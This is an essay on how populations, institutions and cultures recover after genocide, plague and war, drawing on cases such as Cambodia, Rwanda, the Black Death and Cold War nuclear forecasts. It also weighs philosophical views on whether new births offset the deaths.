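Kelly left out Derbent, an unoccupied city that was 22% Jewish and distorted the original result. But without Derbent, the estimated effect is much larger, implying that the average occupied city was about a third smaller than it would otherwise have been, which is even harder to believe. The test also covered only city size, not wages or votes.

The loss of professionals may have been smaller than it first appears. Acemoglu and colleagues write that 68% of physicians were Jewish in the occupied areas with the largest Jewish communities, but their breakdown by occupation shows that this figure covers only people working outside state institutions. Most Soviet doctors worked for the state, and 10% of white-collar employees in health care were Jewish.

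Lower wages are reasonable evidence that people in these places were worse off. The communist vote is weaker evidence, because poorer voters may have had more reason to miss the Soviet Union. Neither measures what happened to Jewish communal life, which the Soviet state kept suppressing after the war. The number of synagogues in the country fell from 450 to 96 between 1956 and 1963.

Acemoglu and colleagues contrast their findings with the recovery of bombed cities in Japan. They suggest that losing one social group can do more lasting damage than losing the same number of people at random. The research on dismissed German scientists is consistent with this, as is some of the evidence from Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge targeted educated people.

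### Schooling, trust and politics in Cambodia

The Khmer Rouge abolished institutions on purpose. After taking power in 1975, they banned money, markets and private property, closed the schools and forced much of the population into labour camps. Some institutions returned soon after Vietnam drove the regime out. Schools reopened in 1979, and the new government reintroduced money in 1980.

Schooling in Cambodia recovered for later generations, but the children who missed school did not catch up. The economist Damien de Walque found that Cambodians who were of school age under the Khmer Rouge ended up with less education than people born before or after them.

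In some places, the damage lasted longer. The Khmer Rouge used National Road 4, a highway in Kampong Speu province, as the border between two zones. Ta Mok, one of the regime's most brutal commanders, ruled the villages on one side, and a more moderate communist ruled those on the other. The land and villages were otherwise similar, and the border stopped mattering when the regime fell. Yet villages on Ta Mok's side are still about 20% poorer, measured by household wealth. In 1998, people there had less schooling and fewer could read. The education gap was largest among those who had been of secondary-school age under the Khmer Rouge.

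A poverty trap could explain why the gap persists. Parents with little money or schooling may be unable to keep their children in school, so the next generation also earns little. Children's health is also worse on Ta Mok's side. But the two sides show no sign of differing in trust, elections or disputes over land.

Bühler and Madestam (2023), in *State Repression, Exit, and Voice*, found almost the reverse across Cambodia as a whole. The Khmer Rouge sent more forced labourers to places with better rice harvests, and more people died there. Rainfall during those years therefore affected where the killing was worst, for reasons unrelated to local politics. The economists used rainfall to compare otherwise similar communes, the country's smallest units of local government.

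An increase in violence equivalent to eight more mass graves of 50 victims each raised the opposition's share of the 2013 vote by 5 percentage points. People in communes that suffered more violence also held more democratic values, but they trusted others less, belonged to fewer community organisations and avoided dealing with the local authorities. Bühler and Madestam explain this by the secrecy of the ballot, since people who have learned to fear the state may want to vote against it while avoiding activity that would reveal their opinions. Their measure of repression was unrelated to education or household assets today.

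The two comparisons may differ because they capture different losses. The labourers who died in the rice-growing areas came from all over Cambodia, and survivors went home after 1979. A commune with many graves therefore had more reminders of the killing, but had not necessarily lost more of its own teachers or educated families than other communes had. Bühler and Madestam found similar effects on people born after the regime fell, and stronger effects where good weather had allowed more people to attend the annual day of remembrance. Both sides of National Road 4 suffered terribly, so a comparison between them could easily miss an effect on trust that both shared.

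More votes for the opposition and less trust between neighbours don't together show whether political life got better or worse. Communes with more past killing also granted fewer concessions over public land and lost less forest, perhaps because officials there faced closer elections. That advantage may not have lasted, since Cambodia's supreme court dissolved the main opposition party in 2017.

### Incomes and courts in Rwanda

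The 1994 genocide also interrupted schooling in Rwanda. Richard Akresh and Damien de Walque found that children exposed to the genocide completed about half a year less school than they otherwise would have, and were 15 percentage points less likely to finish third or fourth grade.

The evidence on incomes is contradictory. Pieter Serneels and Marijke Verpoorten found that households in areas with more violence were consuming less six years later. Thorsten Rogall and David Yanagizawa-Drott found the opposite in villages where radio broadcasts urging people to kill Tutsi had led to more violence. Six years later, survivors there consumed and owned more than people in other villages.

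The second result fits Malthus's account, since the survivors had more land each, some of it taken from the dead. The first includes damage from the civil war as well as the genocide, and civil war destroys crops, cattle and houses as well as people. Both results may therefore be right, but for different kinds of violence. Neither is much evidence about incomes decades later, and the gains in the second case do not seem to have lasted.

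Trust is harder to measure, partly because Rwandans can face prosecution for what they say about ethnicity. Bert Ingelaere and Verpoorten collected over 400 life histories and found that trust between Hutu and Tutsi collapsed around the time of the genocide, then slowly recovered. People may have been reluctant to admit they still distrusted the other group, so the recovery could be smaller than it looks.

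Rwanda's courts are a clear case of one institution replacing another. Only about a third of the country's roughly 750 judges survived the genocide, and by the end of the 1990s the prisons held more than 100,000 suspects. The government set up about 12,000 community courts, called gacaca after a traditional way of settling disputes. Their judges were elected villagers without legal training. The gacaca courts handled nearly two million cases before closing in 2012.

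Whether these courts were worse than ordinary ones depends on what ordinary courts could realistically have done. Defendants had no lawyers, and some people used accusations to settle private scores. But the surviving judges would have needed many decades to try everyone, and suspects would have spent that time in prison. Some families also learned at the hearings where their relatives' bodies were.

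National politics also changed. The Rwandan Patriotic Front, the rebel army that ended the genocide, has governed ever since. Women hold more than 60% of the seats in the lower house of parliament, among the highest shares in the world. The country's institutions allow very little opposition, and President Paul Kagame officially won 99% of the vote in 2024. Rwanda has grown richer under these institutions, with output per person now more than twice what it was before the genocide.

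### Europe after the Black Death

Europe's population recovered so slowly from the Black Death that the social order changed before it returned to its old size. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, review what happened to work, power and religion. The first effects on workers were mostly bad. Farmers left crops in the fields, builders stopped work, and the purchasing power of English wages fell by about 20% within two years.

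Wages after the plague depended partly on the law. England capped wages from 1349, and the cap held them down for much of the 1350s before employers began to ignore it. Florence let urban wages rise, and an unskilled worker's pay there bought 87% more in 1350 than in 1348. But the city held down the pay of rural labourers and fined those who left their farms. In Spain, where labour had been scarce even before the plague, wages and incomes fell until the end of the century, perhaps because the loss of people disrupted trade and farming.

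English lords also tried to enforce serfdom, under which peasants owed them unpaid labour and could not leave without permission. But so much land was empty that a serf could run away to a lord who asked for less. The rebels of 1381 demanded an end to serfdom. The crown crushed their revolt, but lords gradually accepted money rents instead of labour, and by 1500 few serfs remained in England.

In much of eastern Europe, peasants lost freedom instead. A Polish law of 1520 required them to work for their lord at least one day a week, and Russia's legal code of 1649 tied Russian peasants permanently to their lord's estate. Russia did not abolish serfdom until 1861.

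The economist Evsey Domar pointed out that a shortage of labour, such as one caused by a large loss of people, can either free peasants or help to enslave them. It gives workers more bargaining power, but it also gives landowners more to gain from forcing them to stay. The historian Robert Brenner argued that the result in each place depended on whether peasant communities were strong enough to resist their lords.

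The comparison is imperfect, though. The plague killed a smaller share of people in central Europe than in England, and Jedwab and colleagues consider the evidence too poor to estimate deaths in eastern Europe. Serfdom also spread there a century or more after the plague, as landowners began to sell more grain to the west. The Black Death probably weakened serfdom in England, but whether it helped strengthen serfdom farther east is much less certain.

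Jedwab and colleagues also list a decline in the authority of religious institutions among the plague's long-run effects. In several English dioceses, 40% or more of parish priests died. In January 1349, the Bishop of Bath and Wells told the dying to confess to a layman, or even to a woman, if they could not find a priest. Bishops quickly ordained replacements, and the chronicler Henry Knighton complained that many of the new priests could barely read.

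The church lost a great many people but survived as an organisation. It is harder to say how much respect it lost. After the plague, people still gave generously to parish churches and religious guilds. The rival popes from 1378 would have damaged the church's authority even without the plague, and England did not break with Rome until the 1530s.

At least 363 European towns had a Jewish community in 1347. During the Black Death, townspeople blamed Jews for the disease and killed or expelled about half of these communities. Jedwab and colleagues report that persecution was less likely where more people had died, perhaps because those towns most needed their Jewish merchants, lenders and doctors. Many survivors moved east to Poland, where Jewish life continued, while some German towns regained their population but not their Jewish communities.

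### Genocide as social death

The philosopher Claudia Card argued that the destruction of a community is central to the evil of genocide. In *Genocide and Social Death* (2003), she wrote that people have "social vitality" through their relationships with contemporaries, ancestors and descendants. A shared language, religion, work and memory give members of a group much of their identity and make their lives meaningful. Card called the loss of these relationships social death and thought it distinguished genocide from other mass murder.

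The philosopher Claudia Card took the term "social death" from the sociologist Orlando Patterson, who had used it for slavery. Slave owners cut people off from their ancestors and denied them any claim to their own children. Card argued that survivors of genocide can suffer a similar loss, leaving their descendants with no traditions to continue. On her account, genocide need not involve killing, because a state can also destroy a group by taking away its children. The United Nations' Genocide Convention of 1948 also covers the forcible transfer of children. The draft included a broader ban on destroying a group's culture, but governments removed it.

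A disaster that kills members of a community at random ends a larger share of its relationships than of its lives, because a relationship survives only if both people do. If the share of people killed is m, the share of relationships that survive is (1 − m)². Killing half the people therefore ends three-quarters of the relationships, and killing 90% ends 99% of them.

Small communities are especially vulnerable because some activities need a minimum number of people. Traditional Jewish public prayer, for instance, requires ten men. If 90% of the men died in both a city with 5,000 men and a village with 50, the city would still have 500, but the village would have five, too few to hold a service.

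Card's account explains how a group could regain its numbers and still have lost something essential, but the phrase "social death" can make the loss sound more complete than it was. The historian Vincent Brown made this objection to Patterson, noting that enslaved people formed families, practised religions and organised rebellions. Holocaust survivors in displaced persons camps married, opened schools and published newspapers within months of the war's end. Card could answer that social vitality comes in degrees, so whether a group has suffered social death, and how badly, depends on what its survivors kept or rebuilt as well as on what the killers intended.

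Card's account also has some difficulty with victims who had little connection to the group. The Nazis murdered many people who had never practised Judaism or lived among Jews. Card could say that persecution first cut them off from the colleagues and neighbours who made up their actual community. The legal definition covers these cases more easily because it depends on the intention to destroy a group, not on how much the group meant to each victim.

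### The last speaker of Ubykh

The Ubykhs lived on the Black Sea coast near Sochi until Russia conquered the region in 1864 and drove out most of its peoples. Almost all the Ubykhs left for the Ottoman Empire, and disease and hunger killed huge numbers of people from the region during the exodus. The survivors settled in scattered villages among speakers of Turkish and Circassian, which is related to Ubykh, and more and more of their children grew up speaking those languages instead.

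Tevfik Esenç, the last fluent speaker of Ubykh, died in Turkey in 1992. He had learned it from the grandparents who raised him, but his own sons could not hold a conversation in it. Linguists had spent decades recording him, partly because Ubykh had about 80 consonants and only two or three vowels. Thousands of people in Turkey have Ubykh ancestors, and some still call themselves Ubykh.

The expulsion was probably not the only cause of the Ubykh language's decline. Many Ubykhs already spoke Circassian before 1864, and Ubykh might have declined even if they had stayed. But exile broke up the villages where children could have heard Ubykh every day.

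The descendants of Ubykh speakers now speak Turkish, which gives them access to schools, jobs and far more people than Ubykh could. For most practical purposes, Turkish is the better language for them. But they can know their great-grandparents' stories and songs only through recordings and translations.

People can sometimes revive a language from written records. The Wampanoag of Massachusetts, who lost much of their population to an epidemic between 1616 and 1619, stopped speaking their language in the nineteenth century. In the 1990s, Jessie Little Doe Baird, a Wampanoag who trained as a linguist, began reviving it from old letters, land deeds and a Bible printed in 1663. Her daughter became its first native speaker in more than a century, though Baird had to work out some of the words and pronunciation from related languages.

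## Whether new people make up for those who died

The claim that a population makes good its loss by returning to its old number depends on two premises. The factual premise is that the disaster led to enough births to match the deaths, and the moral premise is that one person's life can make up for another person's death.

The extra births that follow a mass-casualty event are usually fewer than the deaths. Even in Aceh and Cambodia, they fell well short. If a country did have one extra birth for every death, philosophers would still disagree about whether the births made up for any of the loss, mainly because they disagree about whether creating a happy person makes the world better.

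### The total view

The moral premise fits best with the total view, on which an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, whoever has it. On this view, adding a happy person improves the world just as making an existing person happier does. In *Taking Life*, Peter Singer (2011) contrasts the total view with the "prior existence" view, which counts only those who already exist or will exist whatever we decide.

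Even on the total view, ordinary births after a disaster don't make up for the deaths, because they would have happened anyway. If the country of ten million that loses a fifth of its people has 40 births per thousand people a year, about 3.9 million babies are born in the 11 years it takes to return to ten million. Without the disaster, about 4.9 million would have been born in those years, so the country loses about a million births in addition to the 2 million people who died.

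Births that the disaster caused would reduce the loss. But even if they brought the population back to its trend in thirty years, the country would still have lost 39 million person-years by then. To make up for that loss, the population would have to rise above its trend, for example by staying a million above it for 39 years.

The philosopher John Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, describes the longer-term loss using the "timeless population", meaning everyone who exists at any point in history. Killing a woman leaves her in the timeless population but removes the children she would have had later and all their descendants. Broome sees no mechanism in human demography that returns a population to the course it would otherwise have followed. This claim is too strong for societies where Malthus's mechanism works, but even there, the people who would otherwise have been born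 before the population recovered never live.

The total view also measures recovery by total wellbeing, not headcount. A total utilitarian would count the grief and hunger of the Black Death's survivors as further losses, and the higher wages of fifteenth-century labourers as a gain. Total wellbeing could even rise above its earlier level while everyone became worse off, if the population grew large enough. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the general version the repugnant conclusion: for any large population with excellent lives, the total view ranks as better some much larger population with lives barely worth living. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, most moral philosophers still find this repugnant, though some argue that almost every credible theory leads to some version of it.

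Judging outcomes by average wellbeing avoids that result, and on this view population recovery doesn't matter in itself. But it also implies that having a very happy child is bad if everyone else is even happier.

### The separateness of persons

Enduring a painful operation to gain ten healthy years makes sense because the same person suffers the pain and gets the years. In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) argued that classical utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, as though its members were one person whose gains could make up for her losses. He objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

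A woman who dies in an air raid at 20 loses the rest of her life. A baby born the next year gains a life, but the woman gets nothing back. Rawls's point explains why it is odd to say that the birth compensates for the death, since nobody has been compensated.

Rawls's objection does not show that the baby's life counts for nothing. Most people, including Rawls, accept some trade-offs between people, such as taxing the rich to help the poor. Rawls was also writing about how to design a society's institutions, so his objection applies more directly to a government that would sacrifice some citizens to benefit others than to an earthquake.

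Utilitarians can accept much of this. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell imagines someone with two poison victims in front of her and only enough antidote for one. It would be a deep moral mistake for her to feel as indifferent as she would between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell's solution is to treat each person's wellbeing as a separate good instead of as a contribution to a single total. The person choosing should then feel torn, even if the two lives are equally valuable.

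On this version of utilitarianism, a benefit to one person can outweigh a harm to another without cancelling it. Chappell also suggests counting the interruption of someone's plans as bad in itself, in addition to the happiness that death prevents. A utilitarian could therefore judge that a disaster's good effects outweighed its bad ones and still regret what happened to every victim. But the view still implies that, with enough extra births, the disaster would have made things better overall, which is the conclusion many critics reject.

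### Making people happy and making happy people

Parfit described another common view as the idea that "what is bad must be bad for someone". Philosophers call such views person-affecting. Jan Narveson summed up the attitude by saying that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On this view, death is usually bad for the person who dies, but never being born isn't bad for anyone, because there is nobody for it to be bad for.

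If Narveson is right, later births can't offset deaths, except by helping people who exist anyway. A new baby may comfort bereaved parents, for instance, or grow up to support them in old age. On his view, lost births don't count as a loss either. In the country of ten million, the dead would have lived roughly 20 million of the 25 million person-years missing after 11 years. Children who were never born would have lived the rest, and a person-affecting view leaves those years out.

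Broome finds the intuition of neutrality attractive but thinks it has to go. An example with two people shows why.

| | Adam | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Lives to 80 | Never exists |
| World 2 | Lives to 80 | Lives to 40 |
| World 3 | Lives to 60 | Lives to 70 |

Suppose that adding Beth to the population is neutral whether she lives to 40 or 70. If "neutral" meant "exactly as good as not adding her", the two outcomes would be equally good, but living to 70 is plainly better for her. So "neutral" has to mean "neither better nor worse", which might also be true of two very different careers that aren't exactly equal.

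On that reading, World 2 is no worse than World 1. World 3 is better than World 2, since Beth gains 30 years, Adam loses only 20, and their lives are more equal. So World 3 is no worse than World 1. Yet World 3 differs from World 1 only in that Adam loses 20 years and Beth is added. Broome calls this greedy neutrality, because adding Beth, which was supposed to make no difference, cancels out the harm to Adam.

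A great disaster changes the size of the population for generations, so greedy neutrality could cancel out the badness of even millions of deaths. In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, Broome considers a pessimistic projection in which climate change kills around 7 million people a year by 2100. Climate change would also make the future population larger or smaller. If that change were neutral, he argues, we would probably have to say that climate change was not bad overall. He considers this absurd and concludes that there is at most one level of wellbeing at which adding a person is neutral, and that adding people above that level makes the world better and below it makes the world worse.

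In *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, Rabinowicz (2009) replies that greediness is acceptable. On his account, two outcomes can be neither better nor worse than each other because it is permissible to prefer either. That may be tolerable for Adam and Beth, but it is much harder to accept for a genocide. If the genocide changed later births enough, it could be permissible to prefer the world in which it happened.

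Neutrality may survive as a claim about what people ought to do, as Broome allows. A couple can stay childless without doing anything wrong, even if their child would have made the world better. The complaint of someone killed in a massacre is also about how others treated her, rather than about the value of the world as a whole. Rwanda had more people in 2002 than before the genocide, but that did not weaken the victims' complaint against their killers. If fewer Rwandans had been born afterwards, the children never born would have had no complaint to weigh against that of the victims.

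### Singer on replaceability

Singer approaches the question through farm animals. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen argued that pigs benefit from the demand for bacon, because without it there would be no pigs. Singer calls this the replaceability argument, which assumes that killing an animal with a pleasant life is acceptable if another with an equally pleasant life takes its place. On the total view, animals are like containers of pleasure, and breaking one doesn't matter if its contents can be poured into another. Singer adds that the metaphor is imperfect, because pleasure can't exist without someone to feel it.

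The argument applies less well to disasters than to farming. *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* distinguishes two ways in which a good life might offset an early death. The animal itself may be better off with a short, happy life than with none, or the benefit to the world may outweigh the harm to the animal. Only the second could apply to a flood, because the flood did not cause the people it drowned to exist.

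*Against Animal Replaceability* adds that the compensating value must be a consequence of the killing itself, and that the result of a series of acts is not a consequence of any one of them. Under that rule, later births could not count in a massacre's favor, because they also depend on parents' decisions. But the rule seems too strict. It would also mean that someone who burned a village's grain was not responsible for the villagers' starvation if they starved only because merchants then refused to sell them any.

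Singer thinks that self-aware beings are not replaceable. In *Taking Life* he defends preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters is whether people get what they want. Someone who wants to finish her studies, have children or simply go on living loses all of that when she dies, and another person's birth doesn't satisfy her wishes. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that if utilitarians aim to satisfy as many preferences as possible, they should let a new person's satisfied preferences take the place of those that death frustrated.

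In reply, Singer compares a new preference to a debt. Nobody makes himself thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. Satisfying a newly created desire only cancels the debt, so it can't make up for somebody else's frustrated desire. But everyone has some desires that go unsatisfied, so on this view every life would end in debt, and it would have been better if nobody had ever been born. To avoid this conclusion, Singer accepts a second kind of value that doesn't depend on preferences, which might include pleasure, love and knowledge.

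In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, McMahan (2025) argues that this repair fails. If the second kind of value can justify having children despite their unsatisfied desires, then enough new lives could also outweigh one person's desire to go on living. If that value can never outweigh an unsatisfied desire, having children is always wrong. This dilemma seems hard to escape for anyone who relies on the debt comparison. Singer has since moved to a form of utilitarianism based on pleasure and pain.

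McMahan gives a better reason to doubt that births make up for deaths. Suppose you can either save a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, or create a new person who will live to 60. Both choices produce 60 years of good life, but it is hard to believe we have equally strong reasons for each. He attributes the difference to the 20-year-old's strong interest in her own future, which a person who doesn't yet exist cannot have.

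McMahan thinks there is some reason to create people with good lives, so a large enough number of them could outweigh one death. He relies on a separate moral constraint against killing to make it impermissible in practice to kill people and replace them. That constraint doesn't apply to earthquakes, so his view seems to imply that each birth an earthquake causes makes up for a small fraction of one death.

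Infants are a difficult case because famines and epidemics kill many of them, and their parents often have another baby soon afterwards. Singer holds that newborns are replaceable because they have no wish to go on living. McMahan agrees that they can be, but he gives some weight to their weak interest in living and allows replacement only when it is not feasible for both children to live, particularly when the first has a serious congenital condition. Neither argument covers a healthy baby who starves. Singer's is about painless killing, and McMahan's doesn't apply because both children could usually have lived if there had been food.

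### The non-identity problem

The people born after a great disaster are mostly not the people who would have been born without it, even when the number of births is the same. Who you are depends on which egg and sperm you came from, and even a moment's delay at conception would probably have produced someone else. War also separates some couples and brings others together. After a few generations, there may be nobody in the country who would have existed without the war.

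This leads to what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Consider a man born in Tokyo in 1950 whose parents met after fleeing the air raids. He may have grown up poor because of the war, but without it he would not have existed. If his life is worth living, he can't say the war made him worse off.

Parfit's cases mostly concern choices with delayed effects. In one, from *The Further Future*, a community adopts a risky energy policy that raises living standards for two centuries and then causes a catastrophe that kills thousands. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so its victims would never have existed under the safer policy. If something can be bad only by being bad for someone, nobody seems to have grounds to object. Parfit concluded that this principle must be wrong or incomplete, since it is clearly worse if future people have much worse lives than others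 could have had in their place. A few philosophers, including David Boonin, accept that such choices wrong no one.

Neither answer excuses the air raids, because they harmed people who were already alive, including those killed or injured, the bereaved and the children who lost their parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about slavery and the Holocaust, which clearly made their victims at the time worse off, whatever we say about people born later.

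The later births don't offset these harms either. Anyone who counts the man born in 1950 as a benefit of the war must also count as a loss the children who would have been born instead. On the total view, these largely cancel out, and if the war reduced the number of births, the net result is probably a loss. On a person-affecting view, neither group counts. The man can be glad to exist and still condemn the raids, just as a transplant patient can be glad to have a new heart without being glad that the donor crashed his car.

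Reparations for descendants are harder to justify. If reparations are owed only to people an injustice made worse off, descendants who would not have existed without it seem to have no claim. Many philosophers resist this conclusion. One common answer is that descendants inherit their ancestors' claims to stolen land or unpaid wages. Another is that a government wrongs descendants after they are born by continuing to refuse to compensate their families.

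### Cohen on existing value

Many people would refuse to let a developer demolish a medieval church and build a slightly finer one, even if they agreed that the new church would be better. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends this bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or for its special relation to them, and not only for how much value it contains. Cohen also suggests that some things should be accepted as given. The bias has limits, so a much better replacement could still justify a loss.

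People fit this description, but they hardly need Cohen's argument, because a person, unlike a church, is harmed by losing the years she would have had. The argument is more useful for explaining survivors' grief. A widow who remarries happily has not got her first husband back, and she can mourn him without thinking that her second is any worse. Members of the new generation are also particular people worth cherishing once they exist, so valuing the dead in this way gives nobody a reason to wish that the new generation did not exist.

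The argument may be stronger for cultures, but that depends on why existing things deserve priority. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that historical significance can be part of a thing's value. In that case, a new neighbourhood in a German town is not an equal substitute for a Jewish community that had lived there for centuries. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the priority on people's attachment to things that are part of their lives. That gives a strong reason to protect a living language, but the reason weakens as its speakers die, and perhaps disappears once nobody is attached to it.

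Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, prefers an "object-affecting" explanation, which resembles person-affecting views. Roughly, a thing loses something when it is destroyed, but its replacement does not gain anything by being created. This explanation is easier to apply to a painting than to a language, because a language changes with every generation without a clear point at which it becomes a different language. Claudia Card's idea of social death avoids this difficulty by treating the loss as one in the lives of the group's members.

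Cohen's bias also applies only to what is valuable, so it gives no reason to mourn English serfdom. It doesn't show that the grandchildren of Ubykh speakers did wrong by speaking Turkish, either. People often give up customs for others that suit them better, and a rule against this would force them to live as their grandparents did. The argument is more convincing against outsiders who destroy a culture and then defend themselves by citing the prosperity of whatever replaced it.

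### What each view implies for a recovered population

Suppose that births caused by a disaster have fully returned a population to its earlier trend, and that the new people have good lives. The table shows what each view implies in this case.

| View | Do the new lives offset the deaths? | What remains lost |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Yes, in part | The wellbeing missing before the population regained its trend |
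| Average view | Only if they raise average wellbeing | Any fall in average wellbeing |
| One neutral level (Broome) | Yes, in part, if their wellbeing is above that level | Depends on how far the missing lives would have been above or below that level |
| Each person's wellbeing as a separate good (Chappell) | They can outweigh the deaths but not cancel them | What each victim lost |
| Separateness of persons (Rawls) | No, because the dead receive nothing | What each victim lost |
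| Person-affecting and neutral views (Narveson) | No, except by helping people who exist anyway | The victims' futures and the harm to survivors, but not lost births |
| Preference utilitarianism with debts (Singer) | Not for people who wanted to go on living | Their unsatisfied desires |
| Strong interests and a constraint on killing (McMahan) | Slightly, but not enough to justify killing in practice | Most of what each victim lost |
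| Existing value (Cohen) | No, even if the substitutes are equally good | The particular people, and whatever was valuable in their culture |

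## What past recoveries say about a global catastrophe

A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. The closest recorded event is the Black Death, which struck when most people lived by farming. The industrial world has never lost half its population, let alone nine-tenths, so any forecast of its recovery has to extrapolate from smaller disasters or older societies. American military researchers were making such forecasts by the 1950s, when nuclear war seemed likely enough to plan for.

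### Cold War forecasts

Herman Kahn was a physicist who became a strategist at RAND, a research institute that the US Air Force funded. A table in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), titled "tragic but distinguishable postwar states", pairs seven possible American death tolls with the years the economy would need to recover. The version below also shows each toll as a share of 179 million Americans, and how long the population would take to return to its original size if it grew at its 1950s rate of about 1.7% a year.

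| American dead | Share of population | Economic recuperation, per Kahn | Population back to its old size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1% | 1 year | 8 months |
| 5 million | 3% | 2 years | 2 years |
| 10 million | 6% | 5 years | 3 years |
| 20 million | 11% | 10 years | 7 years |
| 40 million | 22% | 20 years | 15 years |
| 80 million | 45% | 50 years | 35 years |
| 160 million | 89% | 100 years | 132 years |

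Kahn argued that a war with 80 million dead would be far worse than one with 40 million, so shelters and other preparations were worth paying for. He thought that with adequate preparations most survivors and their descendants could live normal and happy lives, according to *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005), a Washington Examiner review of a book about him.

In the bottom row, the economy recovers before the population does. The 19 million survivors would have grown to about 104 million after a century. If recuperation means regaining prewar output, each person would then have to produce 1.7 times as much as a prewar American. A century of ordinary technical progress would be more than enough if the survivors had kept an industrial economy going, which Kahn assumes in his table.

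Kahn was open about such assumptions elsewhere in the book. His calculations of reconstruction assumed, among other things, that survivors would quickly patch up what was left, that no shortage of a key product would hold up everything else, that people would keep their habits of work and honesty, and that the effects he had neglected would not matter. The historian Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi says it was folly for Kahn to play down the scientific uncertainties. Edmund Levin, who reviewed her book in the Washington Examiner, replies that Kahn admitted them so freely that readers might wonder whether his analysis meant anything.

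Kahn's main historical precedent was the Soviet Union. In *Herman Kahn*, a selection from his works (Wohlstetter, 2010), Kahn noted that the Germans had occupied territory with 40% of the Soviet population and industry, and that the country had lost a third of its wealth but rebuilt in six years. This shows that an industrial country can replace a great deal of property quickly. But the unoccupied part of the country had kept producing throughout the war, with American supplies, and the government never lost control of it. The population also took longer to recover than the economy, returning to its 1941 size only in the mid-1950s.

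According to the National Security Archive, a secret 1958 US government study estimated that a Soviet attack with 553 nuclear weapons would kill about 50 million of 179 million Americans and leave nine million sick or injured. By Kahn's table, the economy would need between 20 and 50 years to recover.

In 1963, the economist Jack Hirshleifer surveyed important past disasters for the Air Force, in a study that Essential Scholars (2023) calls pioneering. In *Economic Recovery* (1965), he concluded that survivors of a nuclear war should expect a period of privation, but that history did not justify pessimism about their ultimate recovery. In his 1987 book, quoted by Econlib, he granted that nobody can prove society would hold together after a nuclear war, but he found no historical support for the idea that people regress to savagery after a disaster.

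In an encyclopedia article for Econlib, he gives Hamburg as one example. The air raids of July and August 1943 destroyed about half the city's buildings. The city's central bank reopened on the seventh day, and within a few months Hamburg had regained 80% of its former productivity. But the raids killed under 3% of the people at risk, and Hamburg could send hundreds of thousands of homeless people to the rest of Germany. This is the kind of case Mill described, in which people lose their property but survive.

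Hirshleifer knew that recovery was easier in such cases. He distinguished disasters that hit one community, which the surrounding society can help, from those that threaten the whole social order. His example of the second kind is Russia between 1917 and 1921, when industrial output fell to a fifth of its prewar level and Moscow and Petrograd lost more than half their people. The economy collapsed further after the Bolsheviks won the civil war, because they then suppressed the private trade that had kept it going. It began to recover almost as soon as they allowed trade again in 1921.

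Hirshleifer thought the exchange of food for manufactured goods was the part of an economy most likely to break down. War makes food scarce, and the government caps food prices to prevent unrest in the cities. Farmers then sell less, so hungry townspeople leave for the countryside and factories lose their workers. If the government seizes crops, farmers plant less and the shortage gets worse. He was therefore optimistic about recovery only if a government could restore property rights and markets. He also listed societies that did not recover, including the Maya and ancient Crete, though he was unsure that disasters had destroyed them.

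The Office of Technology Assessment was more cautious in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979). Its first finding was that the effects nobody could calculate were at least as important as those analysts tried to calculate. In official studies, analysts had estimated the deaths and the factories destroyed, but they had not yet worked out how to analyse national recovery.

The Office considered attacks of several sizes, including a Soviet strike on American missile silos and bases that might kill up to 20 million people but would leave most industry intact. According to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, the economy would recover, but it would take some decades to "replace" the dead in either a demographic or an economic sense. A country of about 225 million growing by 1% a year would regain 20 million people in nine years, so the Office evidently meant more than a return to the earlier population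 size.

*The Effects of Nuclear War* describes the survivors of an all-out attack as being in a race to restore production before their prewar stocks ran out. Suppose they use up 100 units of goods a year, including wear on their machines, at first produce 60 a year, and have 100 in store. If production climbs steadily to 100 over five years, the stocks just last. If the climb would take eight years, the stocks run out after about three, when production has reached only 76. People then have to live on a quarter less, and if hunger or cold makes them work less, production falls again. The Office thought such a spiral could take the United States back to the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages.

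The Office expected organisation to be a harder problem than supplies. People won't go to work if looters may empty their homes while they are out, or if nobody can pay them in money that shops accept. Owners who fear confiscation will hide their stocks, so a government could not easily find out what had survived. Its discussion assumed no significant ecological damage, which the Office considered separately.

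Kahn, Hirshleifer and the Office disagreed more about what would survive a catastrophe than about history. All three could accept that a country would rebuild if it still had working markets, a government and enough skilled people. Kahn assumed that most of these would survive, Hirshleifer said recovery depended on them, and the Office doubted that anyone could predict whether they would survive.

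### Bostrom's ripples and Parfit's comparison

Philosophers have asked how much a catastrophe would matter to humanity's whole future if humanity recovered from it. In 2002 Nick Bostrom divided risks into those that people can endure, because they can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal ones, which kill or permanently cripple their victims. An existential catastrophe is terminal on a global scale, ending in human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

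In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom listed the world wars, influenza, the Black Death and AIDS among the disasters humanity had endured. He wrote that even the worst were, for humankind as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", and that they had not significantly changed the total amount of human happiness or suffering or determined humanity's long-term fate. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) illustrated the point with a graph of world population over the twentieth century, in which the 1918 influenza, the world wars and the Holocaust barely register.

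The philosopher Émile Torres attacked this passage in *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?* (2021). Torres finds it callous to describe the Holocaust and the deaths of tens of millions of civilians in this way, and thinks this attitude could lead people to sacrifice the living for an imagined future. In 2013 Bostrom calculated that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could be worth more, in expected value, than a billion human lives. Someone who believed this might let a billion people die to reduce that risk very slightly.

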